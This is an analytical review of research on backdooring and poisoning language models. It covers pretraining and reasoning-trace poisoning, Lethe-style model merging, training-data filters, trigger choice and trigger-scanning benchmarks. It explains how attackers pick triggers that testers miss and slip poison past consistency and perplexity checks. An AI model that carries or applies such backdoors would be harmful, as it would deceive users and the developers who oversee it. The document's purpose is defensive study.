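Xinyan Hu and colleagues expect leading companies' models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. That is a reasonable worry, but three sizes are too few to say how the curve continues. For example, here are two simple curves fitted to the three averages for the rare string, where A is the success rate in per cent and N the number of parameters in billions:

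| Curve | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3.5 + 4.3 ln N | 1.3% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 18% |
| A = 3.0 × N^0.84 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 52% |
| Observed average | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | Not tested |

Both curves fall well within the spread of the three runs at every model size tested, but at 30 billion parameters one gives a success rate nearly three times as high as the other. The second curve passes 100% at about 65 billion parameters, which is impossible for a success rate, so it must flatten before then. Neither curve is a forecast, and a third that levelled off at 15% would fit the data about as well.

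The three models also differ in how much training text they had per parameter. All were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 59 for the middle one and 25 for the largest. A small model trained on that much text has to fit far more into each parameter, and it might lose rare associations as a result. If so, part of the trend comes from this ratio, and a very large model trained on many tokens per parameter might not follow it.

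Another set of runs happens to hold this ratio almost constant. Each model read about 25 tokens per parameter, with 50,000 rare-string documents mixed in:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The trend disappears here, since the largest model did hardly better than the smallest. But the poison rate fell as the models grew, which may have cancelled out a real effect of size, and each row is a single run. Strangely, the middle model did more than twice as well as the best model of the same size in the main experiment, despite seeing a tenth as much poison. With this much variation between runs, one run per size can neither confirm nor refute the trend.

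These experiments also leave out the stage of more carefully chosen text with which many developers, including the Olmo team, now end pretraining. Xinyan Hu and colleagues say that its effect on poison is unknown. It could weaken the backdoor before post-training begins, or strengthen it if some of the poisoned pages pass for high-quality text and the developer gives them extra weight.

Their backdoor also produces one fixed command. Larger models are better at adapting to circumstances, so size might matter more for a backdoor that has to write a different flaw into each program it edits. Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor was somewhat similar, since the model had to fit the flaw to the task, but it showed the weakest size trend of the three kinds of poison they tested.

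So far, there is fairly good evidence that larger models end up with stronger backdoors within the range tested. The evidence that they learn backdoors better is stronger than the evidence that they retain them better. Developers should not count on size as protection, nor should they treat the 92.7% figure at 4 billion parameters as a minimum for models a hundred times larger.

### Removing a backdoor by merging models

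Ordinary clean training weakens backdoors only as a side effect, but a developer who suspects one can also try to remove it deliberately. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes a removal method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning and worries that the company has added a backdoor to the model it returns.

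The customer still has the original model, and fine-tunes a copy of it on about 10% of the data, which takes little computing power. The customer then merges this clean copy with the suspicious model by taking something close to an average of their weights. To see why this could work, write θ₀ for the original weights, d for the change that teaches the task, and b for the change that adds the backdoor. As a rough approximation:

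suspicious model = θ₀ + d + b

clean copy = θ₀ + d

merged model = θ₀ + d + (1 − t)b

where t is the weight given to the clean copy. Both models contain the task, so the merged model keeps it, but only one contains the backdoor. With t = 0.5, the backdoor's part of the weights is halved, and half may be too weak to change the output. The real method averages along a curve instead of a straight line, and the clean copy learns the task less fully, but the principle is the same.

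The second part of Lethe uses a program to pick out important words in the prompt, look them up in a dictionary and add their definitions. The added text draws some of the model's attention away from the trigger. This helps less than merging but takes almost no extra computation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues tested the method against eight attacks. On tasks such as labelling the emotion in a sentence, the backdoors in their three main models worked between 57% and 100% of the time before the clean-up and less than 7% of the time after it. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2 fell from 100% to 3.1%, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data had left that rate at 100%. The method worked less well in conversation. Against the hardest chat attack, it cut the success rate in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 75% to 16%, while a rival defence cut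 it to 11%.

That DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, but the researchers report only one success rate per test, without separating reasoning traces from answers. Traces and answers diverged so much in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues that a low rate in the answers would not guarantee clean reasoning.

In the one small comparison of sizes, 3.1% of the backdoor's success remained in Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters after the same attack and clean-up that left 5.2% in the version with 13 billion. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that a larger model may store a backdoor more deeply. But only 1.7% remained in a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so size is not the only factor.

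An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. The researchers built an attack to resist merging, and it still succeeded 15.3% of the time according to their results table, or 8.59% according to the paper's text. An attack aimed at the dictionary definitions succeeded 13.5% of the time. These are large reductions from 100%, but an agent that meets the trigger many times would still give the attacker many chances to succeed.

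The method also needs clean data, or a good imitation of it. Using examples written by GPT-5 instead of the customer's own still cut the attack's success rate to 6.7%, but accuracy on clean inputs dropped from 91.3% to 86.2%.

Its most serious limit is that the original model has to be clean. If the poison was already in the pretraining data, the backdoor b is part of the original weights, and both models contain it:

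merged model = (1 − t)(θ₀ + b + d) + t(θ₀ + b + d) = θ₀ + b + d

The backdoor survives the merge at full strength. Lethe is therefore a promising defence for someone who has the original weights and distrusts whoever fine-tuned them, but this reasoning gives no grounds to expect it to remove a backdoor planted through web text, like the one from Xinyan Hu and colleagues. Chen, Sun and colleagues didn't test that case. The developer would need a second model of the same design, pretrained on data without the poison, and a developer who had one could use it instead.

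## Hiding poison from checks on the training data

Merging and further training act on a backdoor that a model has already learned. It would take less work to find the poison before training, when removing an example takes almost no effort. A dataset's owner can check whether each example's answer matches a known solution, whether its wording is unusual, and whether its question, reasoning and answer fit together.

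Suppose a dataset asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. The right answer is 15:45. Here are four poisoned versions of that example, and whether each check would probably catch them:

| Poisoned example | Answer check | Wording check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string in the question, no reasoning, and the answer 16:45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary wording, a faulty sum, and the answer 16:45 | Yes | No | Often |
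| Reasoning that drifts to another problem, and the answer 15:45 | No | No | Often |
| Sound reasoning that also praises a rail company, and the answer 15:45 | No | No | Sometimes |

The answer check is the most reliable of the three, but it requires a solution from someone other than the person who supplied the example. It also requires a question with one right answer, which rules out most advice and essays. Even then, a correct answer is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning before it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this in a setting with no attacker. A model was given the right answer and asked to write reasoning that reached it. Training a strong reasoning model on these traces made it much less accurate, although every trace ended with the correct answer.

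Wording checks work well against clumsy poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of the undisguised poisoned pretraining text as low quality. Draganov and colleagues compared word counts with those of a reference dataset and caught every example of a standard backdoor with a rare trigger, without flagging any clean examples. Such checks don't detect poison written as fluent text on an ordinary subject.

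A consistency check usually means having another language model read the whole example. It is the only one of the three checks that examines the reasoning, but it is slow, and unpoisoned traces also contain many mistakes and detours.

### Why correct answers should weaken the poison

These checks should force a trade-off on an attacker. An example that combines a trigger with bad reasoning and a wrong answer teaches the backdoor directly, but it fails a check on the answer. A clean-label example passes because its answer is correct, but it should teach the backdoor less effectively.

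The reason lies in how training works. Let p be the probability that the model already gives to the next word in a training example. The standard training objective raises that word's score in proportion to

1 − p

If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 90%, training on that answer pushes the model toward it with a strength of 0.1. If the example instead contains a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability of only 1%, the push is 0.99, about ten times as strong. The model has to change much more to fit the wrong answer, and it can do so by learning to give that answer when the trigger is present.

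Researchers who study simpler models also generally expect clean-label backdoors, which use correctly labeled examples, to be weaker. The text in such an example already fits its label (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*). *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, describes clean-label backdoors as weaker but stealthier, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) adds that they often need higher poison rates. The most direct evidence from a reasoning model comes from an experiment by Foerster and colleagues, in which 84% of answers were diverted after training on wrong answers, compared with about 14% after training on correct ones.

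The formula also applies to every word of a reasoning trace, which complicates the trade-off. An advertisement in the middle of a chemistry problem is very unexpected, so p is close to zero and the push is strong, even if the answer that follows is correct. Keeping the answers clean therefore weakens what the model learns about answers but not about traces. Whether the attack works then depends on how much of the trace carries over into the answer.

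Poisoned examples can also pass some checks without keeping the original answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* studies examples whose responses are harmless but still train the model to produce unsafe text when the trigger appears. About 50 of them were enough, regardless of the dataset's size. A filter for harmful content would miss these examples, but a check that each response properly answers its question might catch them.

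### Thought-Transfer

Chaudhari and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve by poisoning only the reasoning traces. Their attacker takes a public reasoning dataset, alters about 1% of the traces, leaves every question and answer unchanged, and publishes the altered dataset. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train or with what settings. A victim could plausibly download such a dataset, since one popular reasoning dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, has about 76,000 downloads a month.

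Unusually, the training questions don't cover the attacker's target. For example, the altered traces might be solutions to chemistry problems that also mention an online privacy product. After training, the researchers ask the model for privacy advice and count how often it recommends the product.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with 14 billion parameters. Chaudhari and colleagues trained it three times over on the 1,000 examples collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, with 10 of the traces poisoned. For a test on programming, they used 20,000 examples and poisoned 200. Each success rate comes from 100 questions:

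| Attacker's aim | Altered examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN (a service that encrypts internet traffic) | Chemistry | 69% |
| Give a false account of aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry | Chemistry | 43% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Chemistry | 22% |
| Import the wrong software library | Mixed programming | 98% |

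The paper's headline figure of over 70% therefore applies to two of the five aims. The original model never showed the textbook, VPN or false-concept behaviours, and neither the textbook promotion nor the false account of aromaticity appeared on unrelated topics. It is still striking that ten altered traces had this much effect, especially as none of the answers in the training data contained the attacker's message.

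#### Better benchmark scores

Chaudhari and colleagues stress that the poisoned dataset also makes a model better at reasoning, which gives people a reason to use it. These are the scores for the VPN advertisement, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before reasoning training | After training on the poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 88.2 |
| GPQA | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

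The baseline model had not yet learned to reason at length, so most of the gain must come from the 990 clean examples. When the researchers varied the poison rate, the benchmark scores hardly moved. Someone choosing between the clean dataset and the poisoned copy would have no reason to prefer the copy. But a user who trains on the copy gets the improvement they hoped for, so they have no cause to investigate.

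#### Poison rate, model size and further training

Success rose from 0% with no poison to more than 80% at a poisoning rate of 2%. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, levelling off after three or four.

Among models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were easier to poison. The two smallest got worse at the benchmarks after reasoning training, while the two largest improved and also picked up more of the attacker's behaviour. This is evidence that larger models learn more from such traces, but Chaudhari and colleagues measured it straight after the poisoned training, so it doesn't show how long the models retain what they learned.

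Two other tests measured whether the backdoor survived further training. Three more passes over a clean dataset of the same size lowered the attack's success rate on the 14-billion-parameter model only from 81% to 80%. Mixing the original poisoned data back in gave 83%. Preference training on 10,000 maths examples had a slightly larger effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, lowering the success rate from 60% to 51% after two passes, but with 100 test questions, that drop could be chance. The same training also made the model worse at maths, cutting its MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

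The poison's survival is less surprising if the extra data rarely covered the attacker's topic, since training on that data would then have done little to undo the poison's effect. Neither test used nearly as much post-training as a large developer would.

#### The filters

Chaudhari and colleagues tried two filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. The first removed traces with high perplexity. When its threshold was set to catch 15% of the poisoned traces, it also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting traces at random.

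The second filter used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace for consistency from 1 to 10. The attacker had added the message to some traces as an extra passage at the end, and had used a language model to blend it into the reasoning in others. With a threshold that flagged 14% of clean traces, the filter caught 41% of the traces with an extra passage and 18% of those with a blended message. A threshold that flagged 2% of clean traces caught 4% of the poisoned ones.

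On the main dataset, the 14% threshold would remove about 139 of the 990 clean traces and two of the ten blended ones, lowering the poison rate from 1% to 0.95%. The poisoned traces in the test were about chemistry and the clean ones were about other subjects, such as physics and crosswords, so some of the difference in scores may reflect the subject rather than the poison.

### Does it escape the trade-off?

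In Thought-Transfer, the attacker's message moved from the traces into the answers, which seldom happened with the poisoned traces of Foerster and colleagues. But the model had far fewer chances to learn from clean answers to ignore its trace, with only 30 (10 examples, three passes) compared with 2,100 in the earlier experiment. The test questions were also about a different subject, where the model had never seen an answer omit a message in the trace.

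Most of the goals were also easier to achieve, since an assistant can recommend a textbook without contradicting anything it has learned. When the goal was to instill a false belief, success fell from 79% to 43% within chemistry and from 69% to 22% in questions about privacy. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false idea competes with correct information from pretraining. The number of poisoned examples and the general subject stayed the same, so this comparison is the best evidence that the high success rates depend on the goal.

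The strongest reply is the programming result, in which the model imported the wrong library 98% of the time, even though this is a plain mistake. But this is one small, fixed substitution in a predictable place. The code would also fail the first time anyone ran it, unless the attacker had published a library under the name it imports.

The model also did not have to learn a secret trigger, because everyone who asks about the topic gets the biased response. A topic still counts as a trigger under the definition used here. To respond only to a hidden phrase, the model would have to learn to behave normally on all other questions about privacy. The researchers checked subjects such as physics and mathematics, which are too far from the target topic to show how accurately the model tells the trigger from similar questions.

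Thought-Transfer also does not test a version with the attacker's message in the answers, so nobody knows how much keeping the answers clean reduced the attack's success. Training both versions with the same aim and the same number of examples would measure this directly. The paper shows that correct answers offer little protection when the attacker's goal is compatible with them. It is weak evidence about whether a secret trigger can make a model give wrong answers to questions it can solve.

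### What a flagged example is worth

Even a filter that catches most of the poison may be of little use if poison is rare. Let t be the share of poisoned examples that a filter flags and f the share of clean examples it flags. With k poisoned and N clean examples, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

tk / (tk + fN)

The DeepSeek-R1 filter that Foerster and colleagues tried flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples (t) and 43.9% of the clean ones (f) on one set of programming problems. At those rates, in a dataset with 210 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, it would flag 134 of the poisoned and 439 of the clean, so about 23% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. With 250 poisoned examples among a million clean ones, it would flag 160 of the poisoned and 439,000 of the clean, so only about 0.04% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

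A better filter helps, but rarity still dominates. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter for datasets of images and text that catches 98.44% of the poison and flags 5.38% of the clean data on average. It might do much worse on reasoning traces, but here is what those rates would mean:

| Method | Poisoned share of flagged examples, 210 among 1,000 | Poisoned share of flagged examples, 250 among a million |
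|---|---|---|
| Picking examples at random | 17% | 0.025% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, on blended Thought-Transfer traces | 21% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1, on one programming chain | 23% | 0.04% |
| *TraceGuard* | 79% | 0.46% |

The first two filters are barely better than chance in either dataset. The relevant measure is the ratio t/f, which is 1.3 for Gemini and 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 18 for *TraceGuard*.

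These percentages matter most to someone who wants to investigate the flagged examples. For an owner who deletes them, the amount of poison left matters more. From 250 poisoned examples, DeepSeek-R1 would leave about 90 and *TraceGuard* about 4. To have 250 left after filtering, an attacker would have to insert about 690 against DeepSeek-R1 and 16,000 against *TraceGuard*. A filter can therefore make an attack harder even when nearly all its alarms are false, as long as the owner can spare the clean data that is deleted too.

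An attacker who knows about a filter would choose poison that it tends to miss, so the filter's success rate against older attacks overstates how well it would work against that attacker. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean maths examples. The best filter missed most of the poison. Its F1 score was 0.378, where 1 would mean that it caught all the poison and flagged nothing else.

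Most datasets probably contain no poison, so anything a filter flags in them is a false alarm. *GradSentry* (2026) therefore recommends testing filters on entirely clean data. Its own method wrongly flagged about 11% of one clean dataset, and it warns that methods that sort examples into clusters may label a group abnormal even when the data is clean.

### Which checks scale

A program can compare answers and count words in a tiny fraction of a second per example, so an owner can run these checks on the whole dataset. Having a reasoning model read each example takes much longer. Foerster and colleagues measured 45 seconds per check, so checking a million examples one after another would take about 520 days, and people would still have to investigate the flagged examples. Such checks make more sense for small datasets, random samples and sources that the owner has some reason to distrust.

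If the poison is only in the traces, replacing them may work better than inspecting them. The owner keeps the questions, has a trusted model write new traces, and discards any that don't reach the known answer, so nothing the attacker wrote in the old traces enters training. The trusted model shouldn't see the answers beforehand, because *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought* found that this does damage. Replacing the traces takes a lot of computation and doesn't remove poison from the questions. It also loses the questions that the trusted model can't solve, which may be the most valuable ones.

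### What tracing the source adds

Records of where each example came from can make a poor filter useful. Suppose 1,000 contributors each supplied 1,000 examples, and one of them supplied all 250 poisoned examples. DeepSeek-R1 would flag about 439 examples from an honest contributor and about 489 from the attacker (64% of the 250 poisoned and 44% of the other 750). If flags on clean examples are independent, fewer than one honest contributor in a thousand would reach 489 by chance. The attacker would probably rank in the top 20, so the owner could look closely at those 20 contributors instead of at 439,000 flagged examples.

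Real contributors are less uniform. Someone who submits only difficult puzzles might get more flags than the attacker, so the owner should compare contributors who work on similar subjects. An attacker could also spread the poison over 250 accounts, which would hide the signal completely, so it is worth checking who is behind an account and limiting how much a new one can contribute.

Source records also help after a poisoned example is found, because the owner can remove or re-examine everything else from the same source. Without them, someone would have to work backwards from the model's behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates one way to do this. It tests whether training on a harmful output would change a model's weights in a similar way to training on the examples that caused that output.

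But a record shows only who supplied an example, not whether a well-known publisher is honest or whether the model that wrote the publisher's traces was clean.

### Judging examples together

Counting names across the dataset might have exposed some of the Thought-Transfer poison, because ten chemistry traces that recommend the same unknown textbook suggest coordination, even if each looks harmless alone. In the programming test, a program could have compared every library named in the traces with a list of real ones. Chaudhari and colleagues tried neither check. Both are easy to run, though a count would be less useful if the attacker promoted a famous product that clean traces also mention.

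Counting words fails when the poisoned examples have no suspicious word in common. The hardest case so far is the short answers in *Phantom Transfer*, which pass on a teacher model's preference for something they never mention. Draganov and colleagues tried word counts and a language model as a judge, and neither flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as for clean ones. When they told the judge the target and exactly how the attack worked, it still caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, depending on the target, up from 0.1% to 1.2%.

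Having another model paraphrase every answer was more effective. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but paraphrasing cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin. For the United Kingdom, the rate rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing is therefore useful but unreliable. They recommend combining source records, audits of the dataset as a whole and tests of the finished model.

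Research on accidental harm has made some progress on auditing whole datasets. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model explored a dataset of 1,000 examples and reported any patterns that might corrupt a model trained on it. A simple statistical model then combined that report with other information to predict whether training would make a given fault, such as flattery, more common. The predictions scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Leading language models that made the prediction directly scored at most 0.65.

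The report also helped a second model pick out individual bad examples, including some that OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter had passed. Deleting the examples it picked often improved behaviour in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Chen, Lee and colleagues looked for faults that appear in ordinary use, so a dataset with a well-hidden trigger could get a favourable forecast. A forecast for one batch may also be wrong once the batch is combined with other data, since Clarke and colleagues found poison that works only alongside matching clean examples.

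Preference data gives the clearest reason to check whole datasets as well as single examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies datasets that carry a hidden trait, such as flattery, only through which response pairs were kept. The pairs themselves are unedited, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the trait. A method that searched for a description of the whole dataset recovered prompts reflecting the trait.

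## Trigger choice, attack strength and detection in the finished model

Testing the finished model may still reveal a backdoor that got past every check on the training data. The chances of finding it depend largely on the trigger. A strong trigger sets off the backdoor reliably, including in contexts that the poisoned examples didn't cover. A trigger is easy to detect if it looks odd, if people use it by accident, or if learning it changed how the model behaves when the trigger is absent.

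Suppose an attacker wants a shop's chatbot to grant refunds that it should refuse. Here are three triggers the attacker might choose:

| Trigger | Invented example | Who can set it off | Looks odd | Fires by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A meaningless run of symbols | Someone who knows it | Yes | Almost never |
| Ordinary phrase | "As we agreed on Tuesday" | Anyone who happens to write it | No | Sometimes |
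| Topic | Any mention of camping | Anyone who raises the subject | No | Often, perhaps on related subjects too |

### Rare strings, ordinary phrases and topics

All three kinds of trigger can work reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compared four triggers at a 5% poison rate, and all had high success rates, including 99.2% for a topic and 86.4% for invisible characters. Success rates differed much more in the agents that Xinyan Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining, where an ordinary string in a file path succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and a rare string on 10.5%.

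The tests put the ordinary string in the user's own request and the rare one in text attached to the request, such as part of a log. Moving the rare string to a random place in the task raised its success rate only to 12.5%, so the difference in position explains little of the gap between the two strings.

Triggers based on ordinary strings or topics also work well in new contexts. The file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of prompts with paths that appeared in it. When three language models reworded the poisoned examples in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, at least 99.58% of the new versions kept the topic. Rewording more easily removes a trigger made of exact characters, although one that depended on the formatting of answer options survived every time.

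A backdoor planted with a rare string as its trigger can also respond to part of that string or to other words. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Results for larger models varied, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. Such backdoors have low near-trigger accuracy, so a tester can expose one without finding the whole trigger.

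Topic triggers can be fairly precise, at least on simple tasks. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained three models to give a fixed reply when a prompt touched on a subject such as fruit, or on two subjects together. The models gave that reply to 91–96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of the others.

### How often would a test set contain the trigger?

An ordinary phrase may turn up in a tester's prompts by chance. If a share q of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n independent test prompts contains it is

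1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, give an idea of realistic values. They ran 5,000 ordinary queries through backdoored agents, and triggers of one common technical word fired on about 1% of them. Triggers that required two words fired on 0.2% to 0.3%. The first two rows of this table are close to those rates:

| Prompts that contain the trigger | Expected number in 1,000 tests | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 100,000 |
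|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 400 | 2.5 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A test prompt containing the trigger reveals the backdoor only if the backdoor fires and somebody notices. If the backdoor works half the time, the tester should use q/2 in the formula, which lowers the 9.5% in the third row to 4.9%. It is easy to notice an agent sending private data to a stranger, but much harder to notice a backdoor that produces wrong answers to maths problems. If a model normally gets 300 of 1,000 problems wrong, that number will vary by about 14 from one test set to another, so nobody would notice two or three extra mistakes.

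Accuracy scores are therefore a poor way to find a rare trigger. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a simple bound for classifiers, using an ideal backdoor that changes nothing unless the trigger is present:

error with backdoor ≤ error without it + Pr[the input contains the trigger and the attacker's answer is wrong]

If a trigger occurs in 1 of 400 ordinary inputs, errors on those inputs can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. A backdoor may do more damage than this because the poisoned training can also change how the model behaves on inputs without the trigger.

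An attacker may be able to choose a trigger that testers miss but users still set off. A trigger that appears in one prompt per million would probably not appear in 100,000 tests, but a service that handled 100 million requests a day would receive it about 100 times a day. The attacker can also choose a trigger that is common in one place and rare elsewhere, such as a file path containing a particular company's name. Most testers would never type such a path, though testers inside that company might do so all the time.

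### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test ways of finding backdoors. They started from six open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The triggers included a single token, a longer phrase, a set of references to one politician, a style of slang, and a famous person as the subject of the conversation. Poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data, usually 10%. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison.

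The table gives success rates in per cent, with the trigger first and without it second. Each cell shows the strongest backdoor for that aim and model:

| Aim | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label harmful requests as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
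| Write in a very negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Disparage one famous person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Attack success doesn't rise steadily with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model was the easiest to make comply with harmful requests and the hardest to make mislabel them. The comparison is weak evidence about size, because the six models come from four families and the largest ones were trained only through adapters. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 79% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but also with 45% of those that didn't (the second number in the cell).

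The backdoors also worked on unfamiliar requests. The poisoned examples for the first aim came from one collection of harmful prompts, but the trigger also worked on three collections the models had never seen. In an accompanying forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add that a model trained to label code as safe when the trigger was present also labeled other material as safe. These tests scored only the responses, so they give no evidence of how a backdoor affects a reasoning trace.

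### Side effects of the backdoor

Most benchmark scores stayed within a few points of the clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by −7.5 to +10 points. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that gave the model a negative tone or made it negative about one person raised it.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers could use an unusual TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. That would work best with a clean version of the same model for comparison, but they assume in their threat model that the defender doesn't have one. Without it, a tester who sees a score of 55% can't tell whether the clean version would have scored 50% or 60%.

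Many backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak, meaning it was easier to make them comply with requests they should refuse. This side effect is visible without a clean copy of the model. Random tokens unrelated to the trigger were often enough to jailbreak these models. In one backdoored model with 8 billion parameters, half of the random tokens tested worked at least 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe".

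The training data may explain this. Each harmful request with the trigger was paired with a copy that had no trigger and was refused. For the single-token trigger, the model could fit both examples by complying whenever a request contained any odd extra token, since no example showed it refusing a request with a different odd token. If so, an attacker might avoid the problem by training the model more carefully. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that attackers could make their triggers more specific.

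The topic backdoor spread too. After training on references to one American president, the 8-billion-parameter model also responded to the names of two others, with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it had learned a broader category of prominent politicians. They are probably right, but random tokens also triggered the backdoor in a model of this size, so that general weakness may explain some of the names' success.

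Side effects may be less obvious in models built for one task. Bowers and colleagues found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that a backdoor can weaken a safety classifier on inputs without the trigger, though not always noticeably.

### Searching for the trigger

Detecting that something is wrong with a model is easier than finding the trigger. In the searches by Hughes and colleagues, the defender had the model's weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but did not have the training data or a clean copy of the model. The defender also did not know the trigger or whether the model had a backdoor.

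Two of their methods used gradients to build a trigger from scratch, starting with a short string and repeatedly swapping tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. One optimised for a compliant opening to the reply, and the other also tried to weaken the model's internal signal for refusal. According to the forum post, both recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. They instead found strings that jailbroke the model, because the search rewarded only jailbreaking.

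A third method, which looks for tokens that bypass the refusal mechanism, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal, θ the model's weights and x the input. The method measures the size of

∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which shows how closely the input and the weights interact to produce a refusal. Call this size σ. For a candidate token c, the researchers compute

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

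A low ratio suggests that the token has disconnected the refusal signal from the weights that normally control it. Ordinary jailbreaks usually had higher ratios. Filtering for tokens that worked often and had a low ratio removed most false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

The difference between 42% and 0% exaggerates this method's advantage, because it only chooses from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches must construct the trigger from scratch. The method fails if the trigger isn't on the list.

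A simpler look-up had the same advantage. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts, placing it where the trigger had appeared in training. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 cases and was among the top three in 17. In one model, so many other tokens worked that the trigger ranked 345th. The look-up takes 3.6 million responses, and trying every pair from the same list would take 24,000 times as many.

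#### Does the defender need to know the aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Any model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when told to, so a search for every conditional behaviour would produce endless false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is a partial counterexample. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples:

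1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. Some of them repeat training examples, often with the trigger.
2. Find fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Attach each fragment to ordinary prompts and look for three signs: the model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal response.
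4. Check whether the best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply, including 7 of the 9 reasoning models in that group, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still get that result 25% of the time.

The search itself needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the last step needs some. That step scored candidates by whether the replies became alike or the code less secure, so it might miss a backdoor that subtly changed financial advice. Hughes and colleagues are therefore right that someone has to decide which behaviour counts as bad, but the defender can wait until the search has produced a few candidates.

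#### Topics are harder to find

The scanner looks for fixed strings, but a topic used as a trigger may never appear as one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory step on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

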